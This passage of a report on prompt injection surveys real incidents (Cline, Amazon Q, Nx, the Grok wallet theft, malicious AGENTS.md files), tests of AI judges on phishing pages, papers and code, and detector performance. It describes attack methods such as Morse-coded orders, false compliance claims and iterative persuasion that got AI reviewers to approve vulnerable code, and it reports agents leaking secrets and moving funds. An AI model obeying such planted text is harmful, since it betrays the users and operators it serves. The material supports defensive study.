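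Bargury thinks the attacker was probably a bug hunter, someone who looks for flaws to earn rewards or recognition. The same account had just probed a New Relic test project that invited such attempts, and OpenClaw is a strange choice for a criminal. Khan's test copy had been public, and the attacker's title closely followed his. Even if the motive was harmless, this was an attack by an outsider, because Cline had not agreed to the test.

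### The Amazon Q instruction that never ran

Seven months earlier, an intruder had placed a far more destructive instruction in an official release of Amazon Q Developer, a coding assistant for the editor Visual Studio Code. The intruder told the assistant to delete local files, cloud storage, servers and user accounts as part of a supposed cleaning task, according to AWSInsider's *Formatting Flaw Foils Attempted Prompt Injection on Amazon Q* (2025).

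The intruder got in by conventional means, through an access key with overly broad permissions, according to AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), the official bulletin from Amazon's cloud division. The intruder used the key to add code to the extension's public repository, and version 1.84.0 automatically included that code. SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with ‘wiper’ prompt* (2025) dates the release to 17 July and reports more than 964,000 installs of the extension. That total covers the extension's whole history, so it does not show how many people ran the faulty version.

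The added code started whenever the extension did and was supposed to pass the instruction to Amazon Q's command-line program. It failed because of a syntax error, according to Vulners' *CVE-2025-8217 Inert Malicious script injected into Amazon Q Developer Visual Studio Code*, a copy of the vulnerability record. AWS reports that the code changed nothing in any customer's systems. Outsiders can check the error in a copy of version 1.84.0, so this assurance is stronger than a provider's statement about its private logs.

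Johnivan (2025) reports in *Hacker Exposes Amazon Q Security Flaws Using Covert Code* that the intruder claimed to be giving a warning. The instruction reached customers' computers, but an error kept it from reaching the model. The error may have been deliberate, which would fit the intruder's claim, or it may have been an ordinary mistake. The intruder breached Amazon's release process but only attempted a prompt injection.

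### When malware gives the instructions

The Nx attack of August 2025 did far more damage. Nx, a tool for building JavaScript software, has 4.6 million weekly downloads, according to *Nx npm Packages Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Weaponizing AI CLI Tools* (Gooding, Brown and van der Zee, 2025). The official advisory, reproduced by the security company Miggo, attributes the attack to a stolen npm publishing key. BeyondMachines' *Supply Chain Attack Uses AI Tools to Compromise Nx Developer Package* traces the theft to a proposed code change whose title exploited a flaw in an automated GitHub job. The method resembled the later attack on Cline, but the flaw was in the job's ordinary code rather than in an AI that read the title.

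The thieves used the key to publish malicious versions of Nx on 26 August. Kurmi (2025) reports in *s1ngularity* that these remained available for just over five hours and may have exposed thousands of developers. Once installed on a Mac or Linux computer, the malware looked for the command-line versions of Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q. It instructed them to list files likely to contain secrets, according to Snyk's *Weaponizing AI Coding Agents for Malware in the Nx Malicious Package*. The malware published what it collected in public GitHub repositories. The security company Wiz counted more than 1,000 working GitHub keys and about 20,000 leaked files, according to BeyondMachines.

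The case is a borderline example of prompt injection. The malware already had the developer's permissions and could have searched the disk with its own code, so using AI tools mainly helped the attackers avoid detection. Semgrep's *Security Alert* points out that a written request can replace program code that security software might recognise. The case still meets the definition because the AI tools received instructions that neither their makers nor their users had authorised.

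The totals don't separate the secrets the AI tools found from those the malware collected by itself, so the number of stolen keys doesn't measure how well the injection worked. With so many developers exposed, at least one tool probably followed the instruction. Semgrep told victims to search Claude's records on their computers to learn whether it had done so.

### A theft through Grok

An attack in May 2026 led more directly to a transfer of money. Bankr is a cryptocurrency service whose agent, Bankrbot, carries out transactions for accounts on the social network X. Bankr had automatically created a wallet for the account of Grok, xAI's chatbot. CryptoSlate's *Grok's crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* reports the Bankr founder's explanation that whoever controls an X account controls its wallet. A public post by Grok could therefore work as a payment order.

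The wallet held a digital membership certificate that, in CryptoSlate's interpretation, expanded what it could transfer. The attacker then posted a message to Grok in Morse code, which a language model can decode but a filter for suspicious English phrases would miss. The two agents transferred 3 billion units of the cryptocurrency DRB, worth $150,000–200,000, according to OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an AI incident monitor.

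BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* reports that about 80% of the money came back and that the rest is in dispute. The victim's identity is less clear, because the founder said nobody at xAI administered the wallet. Most details of the message come from other people's posts about it. But the company that ran the payment agent confirmed the loss and its cause, and most suspected cases have less confirmation than that.

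The failure came from connecting Grok, which answers strangers, to Bankrbot, which treats Grok's replies as instructions from the wallet's owner. Neither agent had to malfunction in an obvious way, since Grok replied to a message as it normally does and Bankrbot acted on a post from the account that controlled the wallet.

### Malicious files and add-ons

Many coding agents look for developers' standing instructions in a file called AGENTS.md. TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* reports that in 2026 Forever Security found a malicious AGENTS.md in a customer's Downloads folder. The file was disguised as engineering notes and contained instructions for the agent to install a malicious package and send out the codes that keep a user logged in.

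Forever Security claims to have seen the attack in progress and stopped it before it did meaningful damage. The company does not know how the file arrived but suspects a compromised website, since browsers can save some files without asking. In a later demonstration, its researchers got both OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code to follow such a file. The original incident would count as an effective attack if the customer's agent had begun to obey the file, but the only evidence that it did is the company's brief account.

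Malicious agent skills exploit the same expectation, because an agent has good reason to follow instructions in a skill that its user installed. Ox Security scanned the skills but not their users, so the suspicious ones it found count only as attempted attacks. Add-ons can also do harm with ordinary malicious code or by persuading a person to run a command, so a report of a victim doesn't establish that prompt injection was the cause. Investigators would need the agent's log to see whether the agent acted on the skill's text.

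### Why attackers keep reaching coding tools

A coding agent often reads text from strangers, holds valuable keys and can run commands. Cline's job combined all three. Anna's email assistant also reads strangers' messages, but it can do damage only within her mailbox, whereas an agent that can run commands can download any program its attacker has written. Rizwan concludes that letting a model run commands while it reads public bug reports amounts to letting every GitHub user run them.

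An attacker who steals one software publishing key can also reach everyone who installs the next version. Khan notes that editor extensions often update automatically and run with all of their user's permissions. To reach as many people through email, an attacker would have to compromise each mailbox separately or build a worm like Morris II that worked outside a test.

Coding cases may also be over-represented, because much software development happens in public. Bargury could recover the Cline issue weeks after its deletion because an archive had saved it. Outsiders have no such record of an email planted in a company's private mailbox.

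### Why OWASP's ranking and its incident data disagree

In August 2026, OWASP again placed prompt injection first in its list of risks. The new edition draws on "thousands of real-world AI security incidents" (OWASP, 2026). However, Coker (2026) reports in *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* that prompt injection would not have made the top ten based on recorded incidents alone.

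Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) explains how both can be true. OWASP collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. The incident data counted for a quarter of the ranking, and a vote among practitioners counted for the other three quarters. Misinformation, meaning false but convincing output, showed the opposite gap, ranking near the bottom in the vote but near the top in the incident data.

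OWASP attributes the low count for prompt injection to effective defence, saying "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". Developers' tests show newer models resisting more attacks, but the best of those results, for Claude Opus 5, appeared only weeks before the list and cannot explain a low count in earlier data. Cline's job also had almost no defences. OWASP's argument is hard to refute because the same reasoning could justify the rank of any feared risk with few incidents. Invicti, which sells security software, goes further and claims that low counts mean the defences are working, but the counts alone cannot show that.

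There is more direct evidence for under-reporting. The public learned of the Cline issue only because someone used the stolen key conspicuously and Bargury then searched the archives. A thief with other aims could have sold the keys quietly within two days of the warning about valid keys. Companies have little reason to announce that their private assistants leak data, and an attack on one company's own set-up may never enter a database of flaws in published software.

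Database descriptions can hide prompt injection even when someone reports it. GitLab's *CVE-2025-10894* (2025) describes the Nx attack as malicious packages that scanned files and collected credentials, and does not mention AI tools. The title of Cline's official advisory, reproduced in the AI Incident Database, refers to an unauthorised release with a changed installation script. A reader would probably classify both as supply-chain attacks from these words. The databases also assign numbers to flaws with no known victim, such as EchoLeak, so OWASP's "incidents" are not a count of effective attacks either.

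Poor logging would keep cases out of the record because the victims would not know about them. The Nx victims had to look through files on their own machines, and an attack like ShadowLeak could escape an employer's monitoring. When an agent sends an email on an attacker's orders, the mail log shows only that an authorised program sent it. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection tags along as GenAI enters daily government use* describes a Center for Internet Security report that recommends regular log reviews, partly for this reason. These examples show that attacks could go unnoticed, but they do not show how many have.

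Attackers may also have had little interest so far. Google's web scan found mostly crude text, and the people behind the Amazon Q and Cline incidents seem to have wanted attention more than profit. Criminals who can already steal passwords with a fake login page do not need a method that works only some of the time. Their interest may be growing, since the Nx and Grok attackers took things of value. Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, also reports that criminals are developing tools for indirect injection against agents, though this is weaker evidence than attacks with actual victims.

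Advait Patel, a security engineer quoted by ReversingLabs, observes that the vote reflects what practitioners worry about and the data reflect harm that has occurred. This difference may explain part of the gap. A practitioner can reasonably rank a rare attack first if one success could expose a company's files or alter software on thousands of computers.

Of these explanations, under-reporting and misleading classification have the best documented examples, but a few examples are not enough to calculate how many cases are missing. Records of blocked attacks would help show whether defences are working or attackers have little interest. If companies' filters stop large numbers of well-made injections aimed at their own staff, that would support OWASP's explanation. If the filters catch little beyond jokes and researchers' tests, most criminals have probably not started trying.

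## Can hostile content sway the AI that is judging it?

Text planted in content can change an AI judge's verdict on that content. In one test, planted text succeeded 40% of the time in stopping GPT-5 from labelling phishing pages correctly when the model had only a short prompt. Crude attempts often fail, however, and some expose the person who made them. Several real-world attempts have come to light, but none is confirmed to have changed a verdict.

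An attacker can reach a judge more easily than an assistant. The stranger who wrote to Anna could succeed only if she asked for a summary and her assistant then used the mail tool correctly. A dishonest advertiser can expect the judge to read the advert, because that is its job, and needs only a one-word verdict from it. Anna would have been safe if her assistant had no tools, but a judge without tools can still give the wrong verdict. The advertiser may also be able to resubmit a rejected advert or practise on a copy of the judge.

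### Obeying a command and believing a claim

A judge can fail by obeying a command, such as an instruction to approve the advert. It can also fail by treating a false claim as evidence, such as a statement that the compliance department has already checked the advert.

Commands are the simpler problem in principle, because an advert has no authority to tell its judge what to conclude and the judge can safely ignore every such command. Claims are harder, because many statements in adverts, computer code and court filings are true and relevant, so a judge can't ignore them all. Even with better role labels, a model that correctly treats the whole advert as material to assess may still give the compliance statement too much weight.

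A false claim contains no instruction, so under a strict definition it is deception rather than prompt injection. Researchers often count it anyway. Wu and Nita-Rotaru (2026), in *ALIBI*, describe false safety claims in code comments as indirect prompt injection, for example. (A comment is a note for human readers that has no effect on how the program runs.)

Conventional classifiers, such as older phishing filters, calculate a score from measurements of a web page, such as features of its address or the similarity of its logo to a known brand's. They cannot obey instructions or believe claims on the page, so a sentence ordering the filter to approve it just adds words to the input. But criminals can still evade the filter by changing whatever it measures. Koide, Nakano and Chiba (2026) note in *Clouding the Mirror* that such filters do well on familiar patterns and often struggle with new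 ones. Language models can recognise unfamiliar scams because they interpret what a page is for, which is also why a false explanation can mislead them.

Fixed rules can create a similar weakness if the content can switch them off. *Where AI Vulnerability Discovery Harnesses Go Quiet* (2026) describes one AI code checker that discards a warning when the code contains a certain marker, and another that skips the whole file. Developers use such markers to silence false alarms or label machine-written files, but an attacker can add them too.

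### Attempts outside the laboratory

The scam advert that Unit 42 reported in December 2025 used both approaches. The page offered "military glasses" at a fake discount, alongside invented reader comments. Text hidden in the page's code was written as new instructions for the AI reviewer. It repeated the word for approval many times and stated that a compliance team had already validated the advert. Unit 42 calls this the first real-world bypass of AI advert review, but also says it knows of no confirmed success against a working advert checker, so the case counts as an attempt.

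In June 2025, hidden instructions asking AI reviewers for a positive review were found in papers on arXiv, a website where researchers post their work, often before other researchers have assessed it for a journal or conference. *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications* (Keuper, 2025) reports that some commentators saw this as self-defence against reviewers who use AI to write their reviews. The papers prove that their authors tried to influence an AI, but not that any reviewer used one or that the AI obeyed.

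*Publish to Perish* (2025) tested such an instruction on two papers. The language model already gave them average ratings of 8.3 and 8 without the instruction, and it still listed weaknesses when told not to. The test gave no sign that the instruction worked.

Smith (2026), in *Mitigating The Risks Of Prompt Injection*, reports that lawyers in Brazil put a command in a petition telling an AI to contest the filing only superficially and leave the documents unchallenged. The court's system flagged and blocked the command. Smith describes the text as aimed at the court's AI, but the lawyers may have been targeting their opponents' software, since contesting a petition is normally the other side's job.

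In *Elliott v New York Bariatric Group*, a Connecticut case, a man representing himself hid white text in his filings instructing any AI reviewer to agree with him and to treat an earlier ruling as a mistake. The court did not use AI to review filings, so the text could not have influenced it that way. The man lost the right to file documents electronically. Smith points out that the opposing side's lawyer is the reader most likely to put such a document through an AI.

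Job applicants have put hidden text in their CVs asking to be hired. Unit 42 lists these among low-impact or anecdotal cases, so it is unclear whether the text affected any screening software. Unit 42 also gives an example of text meant to make an AI label a candidate as extremely qualified.

Malicious or prohibited software can contain messages meant for the AI that inspects it. Cloudflare's *Adversarial deception* (2026) describes scripts that its analysts found in March 2026 on Workers, a service that runs customers' code on Cloudflare's network. Users were trying to hide the origin of internet traffic by running these scripts. One script contained thousands of lines of repeated notices to AI, in several languages, meant to make an automated auditor treat the code as safe. The notices stood out during routine analysis, and Cloudflare reports no script that escaped detection because of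 them.

In all these cases, someone noticed the planted text. A believable false claim that worked would look like an ordinary mistake by the judge, so the lack of confirmed successes is only weak evidence that there have been none.

### Peer review

Experiments on peer review show why tests of planted text should also record the AI's verdict without it. Keuper used a range of models to produce 1,000 reviews of papers from the 2024 round of ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. When the papers contained very simple hidden instructions, the models recommended accepting as much as 100% of them. But many of the models accepted more than 95% of papers without any hidden instructions. Hidden text could raise those models' acceptance rates by less than five percentage points, so their tendency to accept almost everything was the larger problem.

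*When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) measured a smaller effect on a larger sample. Across 1,441 papers, a hidden instruction to be positive and leave out negatives raised the average rating by about 0.35 points, to 7.21. The model still discussed nearly the same strengths and weaknesses. The position of the hidden text affected the rating more than repetition.

Other researchers have found much larger effects, such as an increase from 5.34 to 7.99 cited in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025). That starting score left more room for improvement, and differences in the models and the hidden text could also explain the larger effect. The same commentary describes an informal test by its author in which hidden instructions had no effect when the user explicitly asked for criticism. This suggests that a specific request from the reviewer can outweigh an instruction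 in the paper.

An AI judge can give unaltered papers high scores without being too lenient. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) tested AI reviewers on papers that ICLR had rejected, with tiny white text added after the conclusion. Even without that text, the papers scored above the borderline for acceptance. The researchers had downloaded them from arXiv and suspect that many authors had improved their papers after the rejection. One reviewing system could not process such long texts and usually cut papers off before the conclusion, which would have removed the planted text, so the researchers added it directly to that system's input.

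### Scoring the answers of other models

Developers use AI judges to grade other models' answers, often by comparing two answers to the same question. *Investigating the Vulnerability of LLM-as-a-Judge Architectures to Prompt-Injection Attacks* (2025) represents such a judge as a function f(x, a, b), which takes a question x and two answers, a and b, and outputs a preference. An attacker who wants b to win adds text δ to it, so the judge computes f(x, a, b ⊕ δ), where ⊕ means joining two pieces of text. A robust judge gives the same preference with or without δ. If b would have won without δ, its win is not evidence that the attack worked. Similarly, if an AI reviewer accepts a paper containing a hidden instruction, that is not evidence that the instruction worked if the AI would have accepted the paper anyway.

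The survey *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports an experiment that tested four attacks on five models across four tasks. The highest success rate was 73.8%, against Gemma-3-4B-Instruct, a small model from Google. In that attack, a program repeatedly altered its text and kept the versions that worked best. Because this is the worst result and comes from a small model, it should not be taken as typical of AI judges.

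A direct order to give the top score worked better on all five models than a more elaborate attack based on the winning entry in a programming competition. *Adversarial Attacks on LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2025) describes the elaborate attack, which puts a string of long, rare words before the order, apparently to confuse the judge.

The operator's prompt strongly affects how well an AI judge resists attacks. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* cites a comparison of 15 attacks on 12 models in which changing that prompt alone shifted robustness by up to 40 percentage points. A test result therefore applies to a model with a particular prompt, and an operator who rewrites the prompt needs to repeat the test.

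### Phishing pages

A phishing page imitates a trusted company's website to steal passwords. Koide and colleagues built imitation login pages for ten well-known brands, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft. They wrote 25 pieces of text and planted each one in eight places on each brand's page, one place at a time, which made 2,000 test pages. Some places were invisible to visitors, such as comments in the page's code, and others were visible but easy to overlook.

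Each page also had a meaningless random web address, which should have made it easier to recognise as fake. Four models received the page's code, a screenshot and the address, and had to say whether the page was phishing. All four classified every page correctly when it had no planted text. The table shows the share of pages with planted text on which each model failed, with one attempt per page. The last two columns come from a separate test on 250 legitimate but little-known websites.

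| Model | Attack success, short prompt | Attack success, detailed prompt | Attack success, full defence | False positives, short prompt | False positives, full defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 39.9% | 10.1% | 0.3% | 1.6% | 1.2% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 65.1% | 76.2% | 26.1% | 5.2% | 4.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 75.6% | 61.7% | 2.0% | 3.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 64.7% | 55.4% | 36.7% | 6.5% | 25.2% |

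The detailed prompt, which gave instructions for inspecting the address, appearance and code, helped GPT-5 a great deal but made Grok more vulnerable. The full defence marks the page's content with boundaries that an attacker can't predict and directs the model to ignore instructions and innocent explanations inside them. It also supplies the brand's real web addresses where possible and checks the format of the model's answer. Gemma became more resistant with this defence, but it also classified a quarter of the legitimate sites as phishing.

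The most effective planted texts gave false explanations, for example that the page belonged to a university's security training. With the short prompt, these succeeded 58.3% of the time against GPT-5 and 97.3% against Grok. Instructions to adopt another role, such as a user who knows little about technology, also worked, but less reliably.

The success rates include cases in which the model refused to answer or gave an answer the software could not read. Some planted texts were designed to cause this by requesting a different output format or an endless task. Koide and colleagues count these cases as successes because they break an automated system. Whether the page gets through depends on how that system handles a missing or invalid verdict. If it blocks the page, the attack only wastes some computing time.

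The results were similar on real phishing sites. The researchers took 25 that all four models had recognised and planted text in each in nine ways, making 225 pages. The attacks succeeded against GPT-5 52.0% of the time with the short prompt and 8.9% with the full defence. With the short prompt, text planted only in the web address succeeded 20.0–33.5% of the time against three of the models, but never against Gemma.

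These models are no longer the newest, and OpenAI trains its current models to resist planted commands. That training may do less against false explanations, because a model that ignores every planted command can still accept a false explanation of the content it is judging.

### Malicious scripts

After finding the notices in its customers' scripts, Cloudflare tested whether they could have worked. It inserted similar notices into 100 scripts that it knew to be malicious or abusive, and sent 18,400 requests to seven unnamed models to classify them. Without the notices, the most vulnerable model recognised 90% of the scripts, but as few as 20 notices reduced this to 67%. With 1,000 notices, most models treated the scripts as suspicious, and one labelled 91% of them malicious.

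Cloudflare concludes that the notices lower detection most when they make up a small share of the file. On average, the models detected 67.3% of unaltered scripts, 53.3% when the notices made up less than 1% of the file, and 99% when they made up more than a quarter. But some of this difference may come from file size, because the same notices make up a smaller share of a larger file, and large files were harder to judge. The models detected nearly all scripts under 500 kilobytes and only 12–18% of those over three megabytes, whatever the notices said.

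An attacker can exploit the effect of size by hiding a few malicious lines in a large, ordinary software library, without including any text addressed to the AI judge. The malicious lines can be hard to pick out even when the whole file fits in the model's input. This kind of evasion also works on conventional classifiers.

The language of the notices also affected detection. One model detected 14 percentage points more scripts when the notices were in Russian. Every script in the test was malicious or abusive, so the higher rate may not mean the model was more accurate. It might also flag harmless code with Russian comments written by Russian-speaking programmers.

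Cloudflare recommends removing all comments before a model sees the code. Computers ignore comments when they run a program, so removing them doesn't hide what a script does. But it may remove notes that would have helped the model understand the script.

### Flawed code

AI judges also check legitimate code for security flaws, and studies disagree about how easily comments in the code can mislead them. In *LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think*, Thornton (2026) wrote 100 short code samples with one flaw each and added false comments, such as a claim that a security team had approved the code. Without the comments, five commercial models detected 89–96% of the flaws and three freely downloadable models detected 53–72%. The comments changed these rates by at most about five percentage points in either direction, and none of the changes was statistically significant.

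In 14 cases, one of the five commercial models missed a flaw that it had found without the comments. In 13 others, a model found a flaw that it had missed without them. Random variation would produce similarly balanced numbers, so a single miss is weak evidence that a comment deceived the model. The same applies to a case in *Where AI Vulnerability Discovery Harnesses Go Quiet*, in which the code checker RepoAudit dropped a genuine finding in one of three runs on code with a false safety comment.

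Thornton argues that code is harder to lie about than a scientific paper because a flaw is either there or not, whereas a paper's quality is a matter of judgment. But this test used only fixed comments. Wu and Nita-Rotaru tested both fixed and revised comments against four AI detectors, using 125 examples of an error in which a program may try to use an empty memory address. One fixed comment saying that the address was never empty reversed only 3–17% of the correct verdicts. When an automated attacker could rewrite its comments up to 60 times per example in response to the detector's explanations, it reversed 91–100%.

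The two studies agree that simple fixed comments mostly fail. Thornton tested newer and larger models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, while Wu and Nita-Rotaru's detectors used GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and two small specialised models. The newer models might have resisted the revised comments better, but a third study gives some reason to doubt this.

*When AI Agrees Too Much* (Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos et al., 2026) tested two widely used code review tools, CodeRabbit and Anthropic's Claude Code. Contributors to a software project submit changes with a written description, and the tool recommends whether to accept them. The researchers submitted changes that would reintroduce 33 security flaws that real projects had already fixed. With a bare description, Claude Code rejected 16 of 17 changes and CodeRabbit rejected 13 of 16.

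Standard claims of authority or correctness did not help the attacker. The researchers tried eight combinations on each flaw, 264 tests in all. Only one changed a rejection to an acceptance, and that result did not recur in five repeats. Sometimes the claims counted against the attacker. Claude Code accepted one change when it had a bare description but rejected it when the description falsely called it a security improvement. In another review, it objected that "security engineers would not need to assert their credentials in code comments".

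Tailored arguments were far more effective. The researchers had a language model write a detailed case for each change and, if the tool rejected the change, revise the case to answer its objections. The first version succeeded for 15 of the 33 flaws, and up to ten revisions brought the total to 32. Four of those changes had already passed with a bare description, so the arguments reversed 28 of 29 rejections. One argument included a false mathematical proof that the change was safe, and Claude Code gave the change ten out of ten for security. In repeat reviews of the accepted changes, Claude Code accepted them again 76% of the time and CodeRabbit 66%.

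The only change that never passed contained a function that runs text as program code, and CodeRabbit flagged it every time, regardless of the description. A warning tied to the code itself was harder to override with a description than an overall opinion about whether a change was safe.

### What simple countermeasures achieve

Warning an AI judge to distrust the content has mixed results. In Thornton's test, a warning to treat all comments as untrusted reduced the misses that followed false comments from 14 to 4. Against Wu and Nita-Rotaru's revised comments, a similar warning helped one detector considerably, but the other three still gave the wrong verdict at least 93% of the time. These detectors often labeled a comment untrusted and then repeated its claim as fact later in their reasoning.

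Removing the persuasive text is more dependable. When Alexopoulos and colleagues deleted the descriptions, and the comments where necessary, the review tools again rejected every change that persuasion had got past them. Wu and Nita-Rotaru used a second model to delete only comments it could not verify from the code, and the attacks then succeeded less than 3% of the time. However, the researchers tested this filter on comments written to fool the detector, and did not let the attacker revise them to get past the filter.

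Thornton advises against deleting comments, because detection by one model, DeepSeek Chat, fell from 93% to 89% when they were removed. But detection rose from 94% to 97% for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 92% to 96% for GPT-5.2. Comments seem to help some models understand code, so the best policy may depend on the model.

Independent evidence can also help a judge that would otherwise rely on the author's word. Thornton gave the models warnings from conventional code-scanning programs and asked them to check each one, which raised detection to 96.9%. These were close to ideal conditions for the method, because Thornton had confirmed beforehand that such programs could detect every flaw in the test. The method would help less with flaws that the scanners miss.

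### Accuracy when the content does not address the judge

Many hostile items contain no message to an AI, and AI judges can do well on those. In Koide and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 recognised every phishing page without planted text and wrongly flagged only 1.6% of legitimate sites with the short prompt. The phishing pages copied famous brands, which makes them easier to recognise than a fake page for a local bank. Still, the low error rates on both phishing and legitimate pages are good evidence that the model could tell them apart.

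The evidence on flawed code is less encouraging. Thornton did not measure false positives, so detection rates of 89–96% could come from models that are too quick to report flaws. Alexopoulos and colleagues checked for this in a separate experiment on 247 files with known flaws and 250 repaired files. Five of six models flagged more than 95% of the flawed files, but they also flagged at least 88% of the repaired ones.

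Some of these alarms were justified, because a repaired file can contain other flaws. The researchers examined 240 of the alarms and found that a quarter pointed to real problems. For Claude Opus 4.5, the share was 57.5%. But the models also flagged many of the flawed files for the wrong reason. Even Opus 4.5, the most accurate in this respect, identified the known flaw in only 54% of the flawed files it flagged.

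The researchers then changed the prompt to say that the code was free of the type of flaw in question. The statement came from the judge's operator, so this was not prompt injection, but the results show how much a verdict can depend on wording. GPT-4o-mini had flagged 97% of both the flawed and the repaired files. With the new prompt, it flagged 4% of the flawed files and 2% of the repaired ones. It barely distinguished the two groups with either prompt. Opus 4.5 was affected far less and still flagged 89% of the flawed files, down from 96%, but it also flagged 71% of the repaired ones.

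## How well do detectors recognise planted instructions?

Detectors usually recognise planted instructions that resemble the examples they learned from, and often miss the rest. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, compared 15 detectors. PIGuard, a free detector, caught 95% of the attacks in one collection and 2% in another when Liu set it to flag 1% of harmless texts. Many detectors also flag ordinary text, which can stop an assistant from doing its job. Liu's figures come from tests with fixed attacks, and attackers who revise their text in response to a detector get past it more often.

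Most detectors screen untrusted content before the assistant reads it. In Anna's case, the detector would check the stranger's email. If it flagged the email, the software could drop it, stop the task or ask her what to do. Developers like this because they can add a detector without changing the assistant's model.

### Keyword rules

The simplest detectors look for suspicious phrases. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) built one from four groups of patterns: orders to disregard earlier instructions, requests for the system prompt, invitations to play a role, and signs of encoded text. It flags any text that matches at least one pattern. They treat it as a baseline that better detectors should beat.

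Khodayari and colleagues searched the web in much the same way, so their results suggest how such rules perform on real pages. More than half of the matches were harmless, but that is only about 13 false alarms per million addresses searched. The miss rate is unknown.

### Small classifiers

A classifier learns from examples instead of following a list. Many start from DeBERTa, a small language model that analyses text but does not write it. Developers train it further on texts labelled hostile or harmless to give each new text a score between 0 and 1. The software flags texts that score above a threshold, usually 0.5. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also raises more false alarms.

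Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, trained the classifier that later became PIGuard on 61,089 harmless texts and 15,666 hostile ones. It checks a text in about 15 milliseconds, whereas GPT-4o took almost eight seconds, so a developer can run it on everything an assistant reads. The table gives the error rates from their comparison. The attacks came from the public collections PINT and BIPIA, and the ordinary harmless texts came from PINT and WildGuard.

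| Detector | Attacks missed | Ordinary harmless texts flagged | Harmless texts with trigger words flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard, Meta's first version | 2.9% | 73.2% | 99.1% |
| Protect AI's detector, version 2 | 51.4% | 13.8% | 43.4% |
| Lakera Guard, a commercial service | 46.8% | 9.1% | 12.4% |
| PIGuard | 22.6% | 14.3% | 12.7% |
| GPT-4o, asked to judge the text | 20.9% | 9.2% | 13.3% |

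Prompt Guard missed very few planted instructions, but only because it flagged nearly everything. PIGuard's miss rate may be lower than it would be on unfamiliar texts, since Liu found 1,116 texts from BIPIA in its published training data.

### Harmless text that looks hostile

Words such as "ignore" are so common in attacks that a classifier can learn to react to the words themselves. Li and Liu gave Protect AI's detector a harmless question about ignoring a warning in some code, and it labelled the question an injection.

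To measure this problem, they built NotInject, the set of 339 harmless sentences behind the table's last column. They ranked words by frequency in a collection of attacks and in a collection of ordinary requests, then calculated Δr(w) = R_b(w) − R_m(w), where R_b(w) is the rank of word w in the ordinary requests and R_m(w) is its rank in the attacks. The most frequent word has rank 1, so a word that is common in attacks and rare in ordinary requests has a large Δr. GPT-4o-mini and three human reviewers removed irrelevant words from the list. GPT-4o-mini then wrote harmless sentences, each containing one, two or three of the remaining trigger words, and people checked the sentences.

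Li and Liu also reduced these false alarms. They gave their classifier every entry in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single word cannot be an attack, so any word it flagged revealed a bias. They then had GPT-4o-mini write 1,000 harmless sentences using the flagged words, and retrained the classifier with these sentences added to its training data. False alarms on NotInject fell from 35.7% to 12.7%, and the share of missed attacks also fell slightly.

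However, GPT-4o-mini wrote both the new training sentences and the test sentences, using much the same method. The classifier may have learned to accept harmless sentences from that model without learning to accept those from other sources. Shire and Kim's results support this suspicion. They assembled 1,472 harmless prompts that discuss security or otherwise resemble attacks; 600 were written for the test and 872 came from public collections. Adding similar harmless examples to the training data removed nearly all false alarms on the 600, but left most of those on the 872.

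One detector had an F1 score above 0.98 when tested on data like its training data. F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct, and a perfect detector scores 1. The same detector flagged about a third of the prompts from public collections. None of the three types of detector trained in the study could keep F1 at 0.95 or higher while flagging 10% or fewer of those prompts, whatever the threshold.

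Shire and Kim chose these prompts to be difficult, so an ordinary user would see fewer false alarms. A company's security staff might see more than most users because they write about attacks at work.

### Asking a language model to judge

A developer can also ask a general-purpose language model whether a text contains instructions for the assistant. This needs no training data, and the model can use the text's meaning as well as its wording. If the developer includes the user's request, the model can also check whether the text contains instructions to do something the user didn't request.

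Results depend heavily on the model and the test. Liu, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *DataSentinel*, asked Mistral-7B, a small model, a yes-or-no question about each text. It flagged 89–100% of the harmless texts. Against one automated attack, it missed 8–100% of the hostile texts, depending on the attacker's goal. Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *MELON*, used GPT-4o to check what agents fetched in AgentDojo. The model raised no false alarms but missed at least a fifth of the attacks.

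*Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports a much better result on AgentDojo for a language model that cleans tool outputs before the agent reads them. The model missed 0.47% of the attacks and had no false positives. But AgentDojo's standard attacks vary little. *LlamaFirewall* (2025), which describes Meta's package of protections for agents, warns that its AgentDojo test covers mainly one narrow class of attack, in which the planted instructions are introduced as important.

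Newer models still misclassify some web pages. In *BrowseSafe++* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 flagged 3.8–4.8% of harmless pages, the lowest range among the leading models, and had an F1 score of 84–87 out of 100. BrowseSafe-Guard, a trained detector with 0.8 billion parameters, had an F1 score of 93–98 and flagged 1.4–7.4% of harmless pages. BrowseSafe-Guard appears to come from the same project as the test, so it may have learned from similar pages.

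*BrowseSafe++* also examined whether models recognised the attacks they obeyed. In 74% of the cases in which a model followed a planted instruction during a task, the same model flagged that instruction when asked only to detect attacks. A separate check by the same model could therefore have caught those failures.

### A hidden test

Known-answer detection uses language models' tendency to obey planted instructions. The detector asks a model to repeat a random secret key and ignore the text that follows. If the model's output doesn't contain the key, the detector flags the text, because it probably contains instructions that distracted the model. Otherwise, the text passes. The model has no access to the user's tools, so obeying the attacker does no harm.

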